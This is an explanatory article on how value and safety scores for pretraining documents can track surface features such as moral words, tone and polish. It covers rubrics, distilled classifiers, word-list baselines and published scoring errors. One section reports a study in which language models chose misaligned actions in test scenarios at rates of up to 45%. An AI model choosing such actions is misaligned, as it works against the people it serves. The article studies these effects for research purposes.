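# Surface shortcuts in scoring documents for values: moral vocabulary, length, tone and polish

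## What a document value score is, and when a surface feature becomes a shortcut

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Developers have long removed some of that text, mainly spam and broken pages. Some now also rate web documents for safety, ethics or how they depict AI, and use the ratings to choose which documents a model trains on and which to rewrite first. Such a rating, or value score, is a number that records how well a document does on a rubric, the written instructions that define each score level. The scorer is a large language model or a smaller classifier.

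The people who write such a rubric want to measure a document's substance, meaning the conduct, claims, reasons and attitudes it conveys. A document also has surface features, which are properties of wording or form that can change while the substance stays the same. Examples are its length, grammar, register (sermon, report, forum post), cheerful tone and how often it uses words like "dignity". On the web, substance and surface features are usually correlated, so it is hard to know which of them a score tracks. No published audit appears to test value scores of whole web documents against all of these features. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, and each result applies only partly to documents.

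### Why developers score text for values

Researchers are interested in value scores because there is evidence that pretraining text affects how a model later behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora that differed only in their content about AI, then gave each model scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned course of action. The model trained on an ordinary corpus chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well reduced this to 9%. On a separate set of questions, for which the team had written no synthetic documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. After identical post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, the rates were 34% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus and 9% for the one trained with the added documents, under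 a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

Removing text helped less. Tice and colleagues removed documents about AI using a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the rate on the first set of questions fell to 31%. A pretraining corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so anyone who wants to add, remove or rewrite text according to its values needs an automatic way to find it. A scorer that processes whole sentences is more promising than a list of words.

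### How a document gets its score

The usual method comes from filtering web text for educational value, and *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the FineWeb-Edu corpus. Someone writes a rubric, and a large language model rates a sample of documents against it. A small distilled classifier learns to copy those ratings and then scores the whole corpus. Finally, the developers set either a threshold for keeping documents rather than dropping or rewriting them, or a weight that determines how often each document appears in training. Developers use the distilled classifier because it is cheap to run. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project to build a training corpus limited to primary-school knowledge, put the price of labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with a Gemini Flash model at about $46 million.

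Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied the method to safety, and theirs is the main example here. The scale runs from 0 to 5, and a high number means harmful. (Educational-value scores run the other way, with high meaning good, so it pays to check the direction before comparing papers.)

| Score | Some of what the rubric lists at this level | What happens to the document |
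|---|---|---|
| 0 | Respectful language; no violence, adult themes or illegal activity | Stays as it is |
| 1 | Mild profanity; passing references to alcohol | A language model rephrases it with warnings and context |
| 2 | Minor insults, sarcasm; brief mentions of politics or religion | Same |
| 3 | Stereotypes; moderate violence; brief mentions of self-harm or crime | Same |
| 4 | Slurs, strong profanity; extremist beliefs; encouragement of dangerous acts | Becomes a dialogue in which an assistant refuses a harmful request |
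| 5 | Hate speech, threats; instructions for illegal acts; private personal data | Same |

The annotating model starts from 0 and assigns the highest level that applies, without adding points up, so one sentence can set the score of a long page.

GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, rated the documents and briefly justified each rating. The abstract names GPT-4 instead, but the body of the paper names GPT-4o-mini, as does a follow-up by the same group, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026). The abstract gives 10,000 labelled examples, but the appendix lists 39,000, made up of 30,000 documents from FineWeb, a large filtered web crawl, and 3,000 each from the forum 4chan, from ToxiGen (a set of machine-generated hate speech) and from a collection of comments labelled toxic. The paper also mentions 600,000 scored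 samples, which the team used to adjust its thresholds. The group's public release, Locus Lab's *safety_data*, contains files from the same four sources as the appendix, so 39,000 is probably the better figure for the classifier's training set.

Two scorers then apply the rubric to the full corpus. One is Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, prompted with the same rubric. The other is a distilled classifier that began as a text-embedding model with 137 million parameters. A document's final score is the higher of the two, because Maini and colleagues wanted to miss as little unsafe text as possible. Together, the scorers caught 95% of the held-out documents that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or above, while a profanity checker caught 3%. They also gave many safe pages unsafe scores. Both percentages measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, whose own ratings could also depend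 on surface features.

The classifier processes 512 tokens (word pieces) at a time, so it scores a longer document in stretches and keeps the highest score. This makes a long harmless document more likely to be wrongly flagged than a short one. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless stretches and these errors are independent, a harmless document of ten stretches has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, chance of being flagged, compared with 2% for a document of one stretch.

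A wrong score does harm by triggering the wrong treatment in the last column of the table. When Maini and colleagues dropped every document scoring above 0, the share of successful attacks on the finished model rose from 38.8% to 43.8%, measured after harmless fine-tuning on maths problems. Adding the rephrased documents lowered it to 33.6%, the refusal dialogues to 25.1%, and moral education texts derived from those dialogues to 20.0%. These results are good reasons to rewrite unsafe text instead of discarding it, but rewriting also means that a harmless page wrongly scored 2 is turned into a lesson about dangers it doesn't contain.

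Other teams have since reused the rubric, the classifier and the original scores, so any errors the first scorer made now affect work well beyond the project that built it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) ran the released classifier over a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens in about 579 GPU-hours and treated every document scoring 3 or above as harmful. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) used Qwen 3 8B to apply the same rubric to every document in a training set. Because the rubric has only six possible scores, the cutoff fell among documents with equal scores, which were kept or dropped at random. Sam and colleagues used the original scores as reference labels when they tested how cleanly a model's internal states separate safe text from harmful text.

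Minder and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-rate 975 documents that the classifier had given a 5, the top score. The stronger model confirmed 2.7% of those ratings and rated 61% of the documents benign. The classifier was often wrong about these documents, but we can't tell from the error rate what it was responding to.

### Four documents

Substance and surface come apart in each of these four invented documents, which serve as running examples.

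- *The kind act.* "Mrs Okafor's boiler broke on Friday. Dan from number 12 drove to the depot, got the part and fitted it. He was there till about nine. She tried to pay him and he said no."
- *The sermon.* "Compassion is the light by which a just society finds its way. Let us honour integrity, cherish dignity and carry kindness in our hearts, for in virtue we discover who we are meant to be."
- *The abuse account.* "he use to take my phone an lock me in when he went work. hit me twice that winter. never told no one till my sister seen my arm. if this is you ring somebody, dont wait like i did"
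- *The defence of cruelty.* "True compassion requires firmness. A family that honours responsibility will withhold an ageing father's meals until he shows gratitude. This respects his dignity and restores fairness to the household."

Under a rubric that rewards good conduct and good attitudes, the kind act should score well, and so should the abuse account, whose writer describes cruelty to help other people escape it. The sermon should score in the middle, since it approves of virtue but nobody in it does anything, and the defence of cruelty should score lowest. A scorer that relied on moral vocabulary and polish (correct grammar, consistent style and other signs of editing) would rank the sermon and the defence of cruelty above the other two.

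Whether a score is correct depends on what the rubric is meant to measure. The rubric in *Safety Pretraining* measures suitability for a general audience, so the abuse account correctly scores about a 3, because moderate violence and brief mentions of crime get that score whatever the writer thinks of them. *Towards Safer Pretraining* instead sorts harmful web pages into "Topical" and "Toxic" according to their intent, so the abuse account would presumably count as topical and the defence of cruelty as toxic.

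### When a feature counts as a shortcut

A score that changes with a surface feature is not necessarily wrong, because the rubric may name that feature. The rubric in *Safety Pretraining* gives "damn" and "hell" as examples of what earns 1 point, and it instructs the annotating model to take tone into account. If a single swear word moves a page from 0 to 1, the scorer has applied the rubric correctly, even if one thinks the rubric is bad.

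Bad spelling is different because the rubric does not mention it. Hateful comments on the web may well contain more spelling mistakes than encyclopedia entries do. If so, harm scores will rise with spelling mistakes even if the scorer responds only to the hate. Correcting the spelling in a hateful comment would then not change its score, because the mistakes have no effect of their own.

Now suppose the scorer has come to treat the mistakes themselves as a sign of harm. It scores most pages nearly the same as before, but it gives the abuse account a higher harm score than the events described justify, and the score drops once someone fixes the spelling. This scorer is taking a surface shortcut, because it relies on a surface feature in place of the substance that the feature usually accompanies. A scorer is taking a shortcut only if it would follow the feature when the feature and the substance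 don't match.

Following this definition, we can test for a shortcut by changing the feature, keeping the substance fixed, and checking whether the score moves. If *d* is a document, *d′* is a version of it with the same substance and a different surface, and *S* is the scorer, then *S*(*d′*) − *S*(*d*) should be zero apart from noise, which averaging over many such pairs removes. A scorer that gives every document a 3 would also pass, so we need a second test that keeps the surface and changes the substance. For example, we could rewrite the defence of cruelty to argue, in the same lofty tone and with the same moral words, for bringing the old man his dinner. A scorer that responds to substance should rate the two versions very differently.

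Maini and colleagues published some scoring errors that show why the test is necessary even when the cause looks obvious. LLaMA 3.1-8B, one of the models they tried as a scorer, gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, with self-harm and radiation exposure as the stated reasons. The article opens with a joke in which the earth ends in a ball of fire and the sun sends "radiation right at you", so it looks very much as if the model reacted to alarming words. But Qwen 2.5-1.5B, another model they tried, gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for small children, and its stated reason was "illegal activity". No wording on that page obviously suggests a crime. A small model can malfunction, and the reason it prints next to a score may have little to do with how it produced the score. To find out whether alarming words caused the sunglasses article's score, someone would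 have to remove the joke, keep the material about the sunglasses, and score the article again.

### Why correlation cannot settle it

Correlations across a scored corpus cannot by themselves show whether a scorer responds to moral vocabulary or to the conduct it tends to accompany, although computing them would take much less work than rewriting documents. Imagine 1,000 pages, of which 500 convey good conduct. Moral vocabulary appears on 450 of those 500 and on 50 of the other 500. One scorer responds only to conduct and never errs. Its scores correlate with moral vocabulary at 0.8, although the vocabulary has no influence on them. A second scorer responds only to moral vocabulary and misjudges whether it is present on one page in ten, at random. Its scores also correlate with moral vocabulary at 0.8, so an analyst who has only the scores and the word counts cannot tell the two scorers apart.

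Reliable labels for conduct would easily separate the two scorers, since the first is right on all 1,000 pages and the second on only about 820. But anyone who had such labels for a whole corpus wouldn't need a scorer. In practice, the reference labels for a large corpus come from another language model, which may use the same shortcut. Splitting the score into parts helps only partly. Idahl and colleagues object that a single number mixes several qualities, and their own models rate 18 properties separately, including writing quality, amount of content and safety. Such ratings can show whether safe documents also tend to be well written, but not whether the good writing affected the safety rating.

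The same ambiguity arises when a distilled classifier is trained. In the data for *Safety Pretraining*, the 9,000 extra toxic examples came from forum posts, comments and machine-generated statements, while most of the safe ones came from web pages that had already been filtered. A classifier can reduce its training error on such a mixture by detecting either hostility or the look of a forum post, and wherever the two coincide, the training error is the same. The difference would show on a document like the abuse account, which looks like a forum post but is hostile to nobody.

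## Can a list of moral words reproduce a model's scores?

A word-list baseline predicts a model's value scores using only counts of listed words, such as "dignity" and "cruel". If the counts predict nearly all of the scores, either the model is responding to the words, or words and substance go together so closely in that corpus that counting words gives nearly the same scores. The correlation alone doesn't show which. If the counts predict very little, moral vocabulary probably doesn't drive the scores across the corpus, though it could still determine the scores of individual documents. The baseline takes almost no compute and, in its basic form, needs no human labels.

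### How researchers built the moral dictionaries

The most widely used lists of moral words come from Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgement to five intuitions, or foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each foundation has virtue words and vice words, such as "compassion" and "brutality" for care, and "duty" and "overthrowing" for authority.

Experts chose the words in the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) by hand. According to *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*, it contains 156 words and 168 word stems, where a stem matches every word that begins with it. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of datasets and prompts for finding moral content in text, gives a figure of about 32 words per foundation. The two figures roughly agree if *MoVa* counts each foundation's virtues and vices separately, since 324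 entries over ten lists is about 32 each.

The second version, MFD 2.0, is much longer, with about 210 words per construct, according to *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*. Accounts differ on how its makers chose the words. *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use* says that two of the makers selected moral words and then computed how typical each one was of its foundation. Chen and colleagues mention essays by more than 1,000 people in 58 countries. The two accounts could describe different stages of the work.

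For the extended dictionary, or eMFD, more than 500 people marked moral content in about 1,000 news articles. The dictionary lists 3,270 words and gives each one a probability of belonging to each foundation, instead of assigning it to a single foundation.

The choice of dictionary matters because the three dictionaries share only 88 words. For sanctity, the shared words are "clean", "disease", "integrity", "sacred", "church" and "dirty". An analyst who finds that "moral words" predict a score should try more than one list before believing the result.

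These dictionaries also measure a text's topic, not its moral stance. The shared care words include "cruel" and "killing" as well as "compassion" and "safe", so a page full of threats can get the same count as a page praising kindness. A value score runs from good to bad, so the baseline should count virtue words and vice words separately.

### The baseline and its ceiling

Long documents contain more of every kind of word, so the baseline uses a density, the number of listed words per 100 words. This example uses an invented list of ten virtue words (compassion, dignity, fairness, honour, integrity, just, kindness, respect, responsibility and virtue) and their inflected forms. The defence of cruelty has the highest density of the four documents, with 6 listed words in 29, or 20.7 per 100. The sermon has 7 in 35, or 20.0 per 100, and the kind act and the abuse account have none.

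With ten densities for each document (five foundations, virtue and vice), the baseline is an ordinary linear regression:

predicted score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*₁₀*d*₁₀

Each *d* is a density, and the regression chooses each *b* to make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. The usual measure of success is R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for:

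R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences between scores and their mean)

The analyst should compute R² on held-out documents, which were not used to fit the regression. This is especially important for a baseline that gives every word its own coefficient, because a regression with thousands of coefficients can fit accidents of the sample. Pages from the same website should all go on the same side of the split, because otherwise a site's habitual wording can raise the baseline's R².

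The highest possible R² is below 1 if the scores are noisy. A model may give a document a 2 on one run and a 3 on the next, and no method that sees only the text can predict which. Suppose each score is a repeatable part plus random noise. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from the repeatable part, and it equals the correlation between two independent scorings of the same documents. Even a perfect predictor of the repeatable part would only reach an R² equal to the reliability.

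Suppose the word list predicts held-out scores with an R² of 0.49, and two scoring runs correlate at 0.81. The list then reproduces 0.49 ÷ 0.81, or about 60%, of the repeatable variance. Of the total variance, 32% is repeatable but not explained by the list, and 19% is noise. An analyst who ignored the noise would conclude that 51% of the variance reflects something more than word counting, when at most 32% could.

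Reliability is hard to measure. Chen and colleagues ran the same prompt through GPT-4o-mini five times with random sampling turned off and measured its agreement with human labels for five foundations on each run. To two decimal places, 24 of the 25 figures were identical across runs, though individual labels could still have changed in ways that cancelled out. A distilled classifier gives the same document the same score every time, so its reliability on repeat runs is exactly 1 and sets no ceiling below 1 on the list's R². One could compare scores from two different models instead, but their correlation measures what the models share. If one model's scores track moral words closely and the other's don't, the list's R² for the first can exceed the correlation between the two, which puts the "share of repeatable variance" above 100%.

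A scorer can also reach an R² of 0.60 without relying on moral vocabulary. In the earlier example of 1,000 pages, the scorer responded only to conduct and never erred, yet its scores correlated with moral vocabulary at 0.8, an R² of 0.64. A scorer with a low R² may still depend on surface features that no moral dictionary covers, such as cheerful wording, which analysts measure with sentiment lists.

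### What the model adds to the words

Human ratings make the baseline more informative because they show whether the part of the model's scores that the word list misses helps predict human judgment. In the same hypothetical case, people have also rated a sample of the documents on the same rubric. The model's scores correlate with the human ratings at 0.60. The word list's predictions correlate with the human ratings at 0.45 and with the model's scores at 0.70 (the square root of the 0.49 above).

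The partial correlation between score and human rating is the correlation that remains after removing from both whatever the words predict:

(0.60 − 0.45 × 0.70) ÷ √((1 − 0.45²) × (1 − 0.70²)) = 0.285 ÷ 0.638 ≈ 0.45

If a scorer only counted listed words and added random noise, and the word count had the same two correlations, its scores would correlate with the human ratings at 0.45 × 0.70, or 0.315, and the partial correlation would be zero. The hypothetical model does much better, so it responds to something besides the list that people also respond to.

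With the model's score held constant, the same formula gives a partial correlation of only 0.05 between the words and the human ratings. In this case the list adds almost no information about the human ratings beyond what the score provides, even though it reproduces 60% of the score's repeatable variance. A team that saw only the 60% figure might have abandoned a fairly good scorer.

This test depends on reliable human ratings. Raters who skim a long page may also be impressed by words like "dignity" and "compassion", and their ratings would then reflect the same shortcut that the test is meant to find.

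### How lists and models compare on human moral labels

Several teams have measured how well word lists, fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models match human labels for whether a text expresses a given moral foundation. These studies did not examine value scores, and their texts were short. In the collections that Chen and colleagues used, tweets average 19 tokens, news passages 28 and Reddit comments 42.

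Chen and colleagues compared the MFD 2.0 dictionary with GPT-4o-mini and Mformer. They prompted GPT-4o-mini about all five foundations at once. Mformer is a set of five small language models that the group had earlier fine-tuned on human labels from Twitter, news and Reddit. They measured AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random text with the label above a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing. On held-out texts from the three sources, Mformer did best overall, followed by GPT-4o-mini and then the dictionary. On Reddit, GPT-4o-mini's AUC ranged from 0.74 for fairness to 0.84 for care.

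Mformer's advantage mostly disappeared on text from other sources. Across four collections that Mformer had not trained on, the prompted model was significantly better, except on a set of longer arguments. One of the four was a set of short vignettes that psychologists wrote to study how people sort moral violations. Like the kind act, the vignettes describe behaviour, so they contain few words that a list of value words would count. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) reported an AUC of 0.95 for Mformer on authority in these vignettes, but the prompted model later beat it on all five foundations.

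Word counts did much better on a set of longer, more formal texts: 2,436 paragraphs from ethnographies of 60 societies, averaging 96 tokens, which three people labelled for seven kinds of cooperation. A dictionary built for that scheme, using words chosen by experts and related words from a lexical database, nearly tied with the prompted model. For heroism, every method scored 0.87 or 0.88. For reciprocity, the model led by 0.85 to 0.81, and for family, the dictionary led by 0.89 to 0.84. Ethnographers probably use fairly regular terms for kinship, which would help a word list. Two of the three labellers also co-wrote the study behind the dictionary, so they may have applied a similar understanding of each category. Still, these paragraphs resemble web documents more than tweets do, and the model gained very little on them from reading the sentences.

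Chen and colleagues also tried to improve the prompted model by giving it a word list. In the most explicit version, they trained a logistic regression for each foundation on the presence or absence of each MFD 2.0 word, then averaged its probability with the model's:

combined = λ × word-based probability + (1 − λ) × model's probability

They chose λ, the weight on the words, to maximize AUC, which gave 0.74 for authority, 0.61 for care, 0.11 for fairness, 0.60 for loyalty and 0.78 for sanctity. The words had less influence than these weights suggest. For authority, a sentence with no listed words gets a word-based probability of 0.21, and adding "respect", the word with the largest weight, raises it to only 0.27. After weighting, this adds about 0.04 to the combined probability, compared with 0.26 when the model's answer changes from a confident no to a confident yes.

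The combination beat the model alone in 4 of 15 comparisons (five foundations on three datasets). Putting the 88 shared words into the prompt helped in 5, and a list revised to fix the model's mistakes helped in 7. None of the three gave a statistically significant improvement overall. This resembles the hypothetical case, where the words added almost nothing once the score was known.

The fitted weights also show how unreliable a dictionary's categories are. "Disease" is one of the six sanctity words common to all three dictionaries, yet its weight was −0.47, so a text containing it was less likely to have the sanctity label. Common swear words, which MFD 2.0 also lists under sanctity, had negative weights too. For fairness, "steal" had a weight of 1.40, while "stealing" had a weight of −0.29.

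Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, viewed prompted models less favourably. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small model from Microsoft, on tweets or Reddit comments, and compared it with prompted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They state that dictionaries have very low accuracy, but they are summarising earlier work, not reporting a result of their experiment. The table gives their Reddit results as F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that deserve the label with the share of texts deserving the label that the method flags.

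| Foundation | DeBERTa, trained on Reddit | DeBERTa, trained on the other platform | Claude Sonnet 4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Authority | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Loyalty | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Sanctity | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Skórski and Landowska conclude that fine-tuning remains better than prompting. The middle column weakens that conclusion, since the classifier loses most of its lead when it is trained on one platform and tested on the other. It may have learned wording specific to the training platform, or the habits of that platform's annotators. Distilled classifiers for value scores are also fine-tuned, so a good match on held-out documents from the training sources could overstate how well they would do on documents from elsewhere.

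The study also found that prompted models miss most moral content of some kinds. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 70% of the Reddit comments labelled for sanctity, and GPT-4o-mini missed 90%. But a comment got the label if even one annotator chose it, so a model that agreed with the majority of annotators would also have missed many.

*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), by the same two authors, drops this rule and covers more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people. Its statistical model estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of error, and uses those estimates to calculate the probability that a text really has the label. Annotators who are usually right therefore count for more. By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 8% of the sanctity comments on Reddit rather than 70%. On average, the language models missed 19% of moral content and wrongly flagged 16% of the rest. The human annotators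 missed 53% and wrongly flagged 10%. The language models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators.

The second set of figures probably overstates the models' performance. Skórski and Landowska entered each language model as one more annotator, so its own labels helped to determine the estimated truth. The news collection has 73,001 annotations for 54,867 passages, or 1.3 per passage, so the model supplied more than two in five of the labels there. Tweets and Reddit comments had between three and four human annotations each, so the model had less influence on those. For the word-list baseline too, the "correlation with human ratings" can change enormously with the rule for combining raters who disagree.

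### Which words moral classifiers rely on

Another way to compare a classifier with a list is to extract a list from the classifier. Liscio et al. (2023) did this in *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality*, using 35,000 tweets on seven topics, such as the Baltimore protests and Hurricane Sandy. For each topic, they applied SHAP to a classifier trained on that topic's tweets. SHAP divides a prediction among the input words according to how much each one contributed. The words that contributed most to a moral category formed that category's lexicon for the topic.

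The lexicons differed between topics even for the same moral category. Tweets about All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter used broadly similar moral language, except for subversion, the vice side of authority. The words that indicated subversion included "overthrow" and "mayhem" in All Lives Matter tweets, and "encourage" and "defiance" in Black Lives Matter tweets. A classifier trained on one topic did better on another when the two topics' lexicons were more similar (correlation 0.79).

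These were small classifiers of tweets, from before prompted models became the usual tool. A word's contribution was measured within whole tweets, so a large contribution from "defiance" doesn't mean that the classifier would respond to the word alone. Researchers have since tested responses to single words directly in the reward models that grade chatbot answers. Still, the result counts against using one fixed dictionary for the whole web. A list could predict scores well on sermons and badly on court reports, and a single R² would average over the difference, so it is better to report R² separately for each kind of page.

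### A list can fail with people and still match the model

To find out whether a list of moral words can reproduce a model's scores, someone has to measure the correlation between the two on the documents themselves. A model that matches human labels better than the list does may still be counting words, because the list and the model may make the same mistakes. If a list correlates with human ratings at 0.30 and a model's scores correlate with them at 0.60, the correlation between the list and the scores can be anywhere from −0.58 to 0.94.

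*Deep Ignorance* (2025) comes close to such a test, although it concerns dangerous biology rather than values. The team wanted to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, extract technical keywords from 15,231 relevant papers and keep only those that indicated biological risk on their own, which left 6,178 terms. On a test set that included web documents labelled by Llama, the list caught 98% of the risky documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were risky. With the reported accuracy of 55%, these figures imply that the list flagged about 69% of the harmless documents.

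That list did not come close to reproducing the labels, even though it had two advantages that a list of moral words would lack. Technical terms in biology are rare elsewhere, whereas "care" and "respect" are common in all kinds of writing. A Llama model also helped both to choose the terms and to label the web documents, which should have improved the agreement between the list and the labels.

Bo Chen (2026), in *Quantifying the Sources of Instability in LLM-Based Stance Analysis of Public Discourse*, compares a keyword list with a language model on longer and more varied speech. Chen scored 256 YouTube interviews with 41 public figures twice, once with the keyword list and once with DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelling each sentence. Both methods measured how negative and how emphatic the speech was. Chen then tested whether a speaker's more negative interviews were also the more emphatic ones.

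The two methods gave opposite answers in 49% of cases, about what random guessing would produce. This is weak evidence that the methods really disagree, because 37 of the 41 speakers had only four or five videos, and correlations from so few points are mostly noise. The four speakers with 16 or more videos are better evidence. The two correlations differed by 0.90 for the economist Kenneth Rogoff and by 0.82 for the geopolitical analyst Peter Zeihan, with opposite signs in both cases. The differences for the investors Ray Dalio and Cathie Wood were 0.33 and 0.10.

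The overall share of negative speech, meanwhile, stayed within about six percentage points whichever method Chen used. Two scorers can therefore agree about a corpus on average and disagree about how its parts relate to each other. The interviews don't provide evidence about moral words specifically, but the same problem can arise with value scores, so comparing averages can't replace comparing the list and the scorer document by document.

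### Negation, quotation and irony

Counting moral words produces predictable errors, probably most often because the words also have ordinary meanings. "Just" is a virtue word in "a just society" but has no moral meaning in "I just got home". The authority words common to all three dictionaries include "order", "permit" and "president", so a shop that writes "order now" on every page will score high on authority.

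Negation reverses a word's meaning but doesn't change the count. Chen's keyword list has a rule for this, which counts "not strong" as a sign of decline. Such rules work when the negating word is close by, but they are likely to miss a sentence like "Nobody at the home, in all those years, showed him any kindness", where ten words separate "Nobody" from "kindness". Quotation is harder to handle, since a court report may repeat a threat word for word to record a conviction. Irony is harder still. "How compassionate of them to lock the fire exits" contains one virtue word and no vice words.

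Chen and colleagues used a Reddit comment as a worked example in one of their prompts. The commenter recalls a debate in which Emmanuel Macron said he did not think a rival party's voters were evil, and his opponent sarcastically repeated the word. The commenter calls no one evil, but Chen and colleagues still told the model to mark the comment for sanctity, on the grounds that "evil is linked to Degradation". That is defensible in a project that asks which moral subjects a text touches on, but in a rubric for values it would teach the model to score texts by their moral vocabulary. Anyone who puts worked examples into a scoring prompt should check that the reasons given in them refer to how the text uses a word.

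These errors tend to have a small effect on whole documents. One negated virtue word on a page of 2,000 words changes the density by 0.05 per 100 words. The effect is largest on short texts and on pages that are ironic or critical throughout, such as satire or a history of propaganda.

Such pages also help test the scorer. After fitting the baseline, an analyst can sort the documents by the gap between the predicted and actual scores and read those with the largest gaps. If the scorer gives the defence of cruelty a low score despite its 20.7 virtue words per 100, its score depends on more than the listed words. The analyst should also read satirical and quotation-heavy pages with small gaps, because the scorer and the baseline may both be wrong about them.

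### When a crude list is good enough

A word list that measures values poorly can still improve a model when used to filter its training data. Tice and colleagues used one to remove writing about AI from a pretraining corpus, and the way they built it shows that the task required little precision. They wrote 685 terms in nine categories. Some terms were enough to flag a document on their own, including the names of AI companies, fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and technical words such as "transformer". The list also flagged any document that contained both a term for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative term, such as "kills" or "dangerous", anywhere in the text.

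The team tuned the list on 529 documents they had labelled themselves. They wanted to catch all 230 that showed machines or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the corpus. The final list flagged 9.30%. The flagged documents included a podcast transcript promoting a course on networking, in which a guest had speculated about "genocidal conflict" with another intelligent species. Another was a news report of a public meeting about the ethics of military AI, which might well have scored as harmless or good under a rubric on depictions of AI.

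Removing the flagged documents reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, as described earlier, and from 40% to 22% on the second set of questions. However, the list removed neutral and favourable writing about AI along with hostile writing, so these results don't show that it had identified the bad depictions. The team also didn't train a model on a corpus filtered by a scorer that reads whole sentences, which would have shown how much the list's crudeness limited the improvement.

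In this experiment, the team replaced flagged documents with repeats of documents they had kept, so a false alarm did little more than make the corpus slightly less varied. Tice and colleagues call the filter unsuitable for production training runs. False alarms do more harm when a flag triggers a rewrite, as in *Safety Pretraining*. They would do the most harm if developers used a list of virtue words to choose which documents to repeat during training, because the model would see the defence of cruelty several times and might never see the kind act.

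## What highly scored and flagged documents look like

Anyone can predict a word list's errors by reading the list, but finding out what a model or classifier has picked requires reading the documents. Developers have published little from such reading for value scores, but much more for quality scores, which rate how educational or well written a page is and come from nearly the same method.

### Moral lessons made from flagged pages

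The moral education texts from *Safety Pretraining* are articles that LLaMA 3.1-8B wrote from the refusal dialogues, which came from web pages with a harm score of 4 or 5. The released articles carry labels such as "score_4_morals". In Maini and colleagues' rubric, 4 means "clearly unsafe" and 5 means "highly unsafe", so the number describes the source page. A developer who took it for a rating of the article's morals would mistake a more harmful source page for a more moral article.

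One public subset holds 72,943 of about 2.8 million articles, selected by web address to keep sources with permissive licences, such as wikis and government sites. The 16 articles in its preview, all labelled 4, have much more in common than their source pages do. Eleven of the titles begin with "The Importance of", and eleven contain a form of the word "respect". The phrase "it's essential" appears in the first few lines of fifteen articles.

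| Source page | What the moral lesson is about |
|---|---|
| Wiki article on the Soviet 9th Tank Division | Respecting the privacy of veterans and their families |
| Wikipedia article on China's Liu Song dynasty | Not creating fake Wikipedia pages |
| US Forest Service page on wildlife and fish | Collecting research data ethically |
| Wikipedia article on Lever Brothers, a soap company | Writing sensitively about forced labour |
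| Wikipedia timeline of racial tension in Omaha | Approaching sensitive topics with respect |

These 16 articles are an illustration, not a random sample, and the licence filter favours encyclopedias, so the full collection may look different.

The prompts probably explain why the documents are so similar. The dialogue prompt requires the user's request to contain problematic elements of the page, in categories such as hacking, fraud, disinformation and privacy. If the page contains nothing harmful, the model has to invent something. For a page on the history of a tank division, for example, the user could ask for private details about its veterans, and the refusal would then be about privacy. The article prompt requires headings and the language of educational websites, so the articles are all written in the same register.

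The resulting articles are like sermons, with long passages in praise of respect and responsibility but almost no one doing anything. A distilled classifier trained on them as examples of good values could learn to detect phrases like "it's essential to" instead of the values themselves.

### Violent subject matter or harmful content?

A score of 4 doesn't reveal whether the scorer flagged a page for describing violence or for encouraging it, because the rubric can put both at that level. Level 4 includes encouraging violence, but it also includes "detailed references to illegal activities". An encyclopedia article that describes a series of murders in detail fits that wording even though it recommends nothing. This could explain the 4s given to the Omaha timeline and to another page in the preview, a biography of Arthur Thistlewood, who plotted to murder the British cabinet in 1820. For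 pages like these, the scorer may have applied the rubric correctly. The wildlife page is harder to explain, since nothing in its title or address suggests any level above 0.

Maini and colleagues print one page that was clearly flagged for its subject matter. It is the caption to a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, followed by an invitation to sign in and comment. The caption explains what the picture shows and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs, without endorsing anything. The pipeline rewrote the page as a conversation in which a parent tells a child about a sad picture, and the printed part of that conversation omits the city, the year and the number of victims. The team presents this as a success, which fits its aim of making text suitable for a general audience, but a team looking for bad values would have had no reason to change the caption.

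A page's score is also unreliable. Measured against GPT-4o-mini's ratings, the combined scorer had an average F1 of 0.36 across the six levels, where 1 would be perfect. It did better at a coarser task, finding 75% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 3 or above. A score of 4 is therefore weak evidence that a page meets the description of level 4. People would have to read a random sample of flagged pages to estimate how many describe harm and how many promote it.

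Maini and colleagues checked the scores against the whole corpus, using lists of phrases in 14 categories of harm. Documents with lower harm scores contained fewer of the phrases. But the lists include "suicide hotline" and "defamation lawsuit", which are common on pages that help people or report the news. The self-harm list also includes "do it yourself", which would match a page about tiling a bathroom. The trend shows that harm scores rise with dangerous subject matter. They may also rise with harmful intent, but the phrase counts can't distinguish the two.

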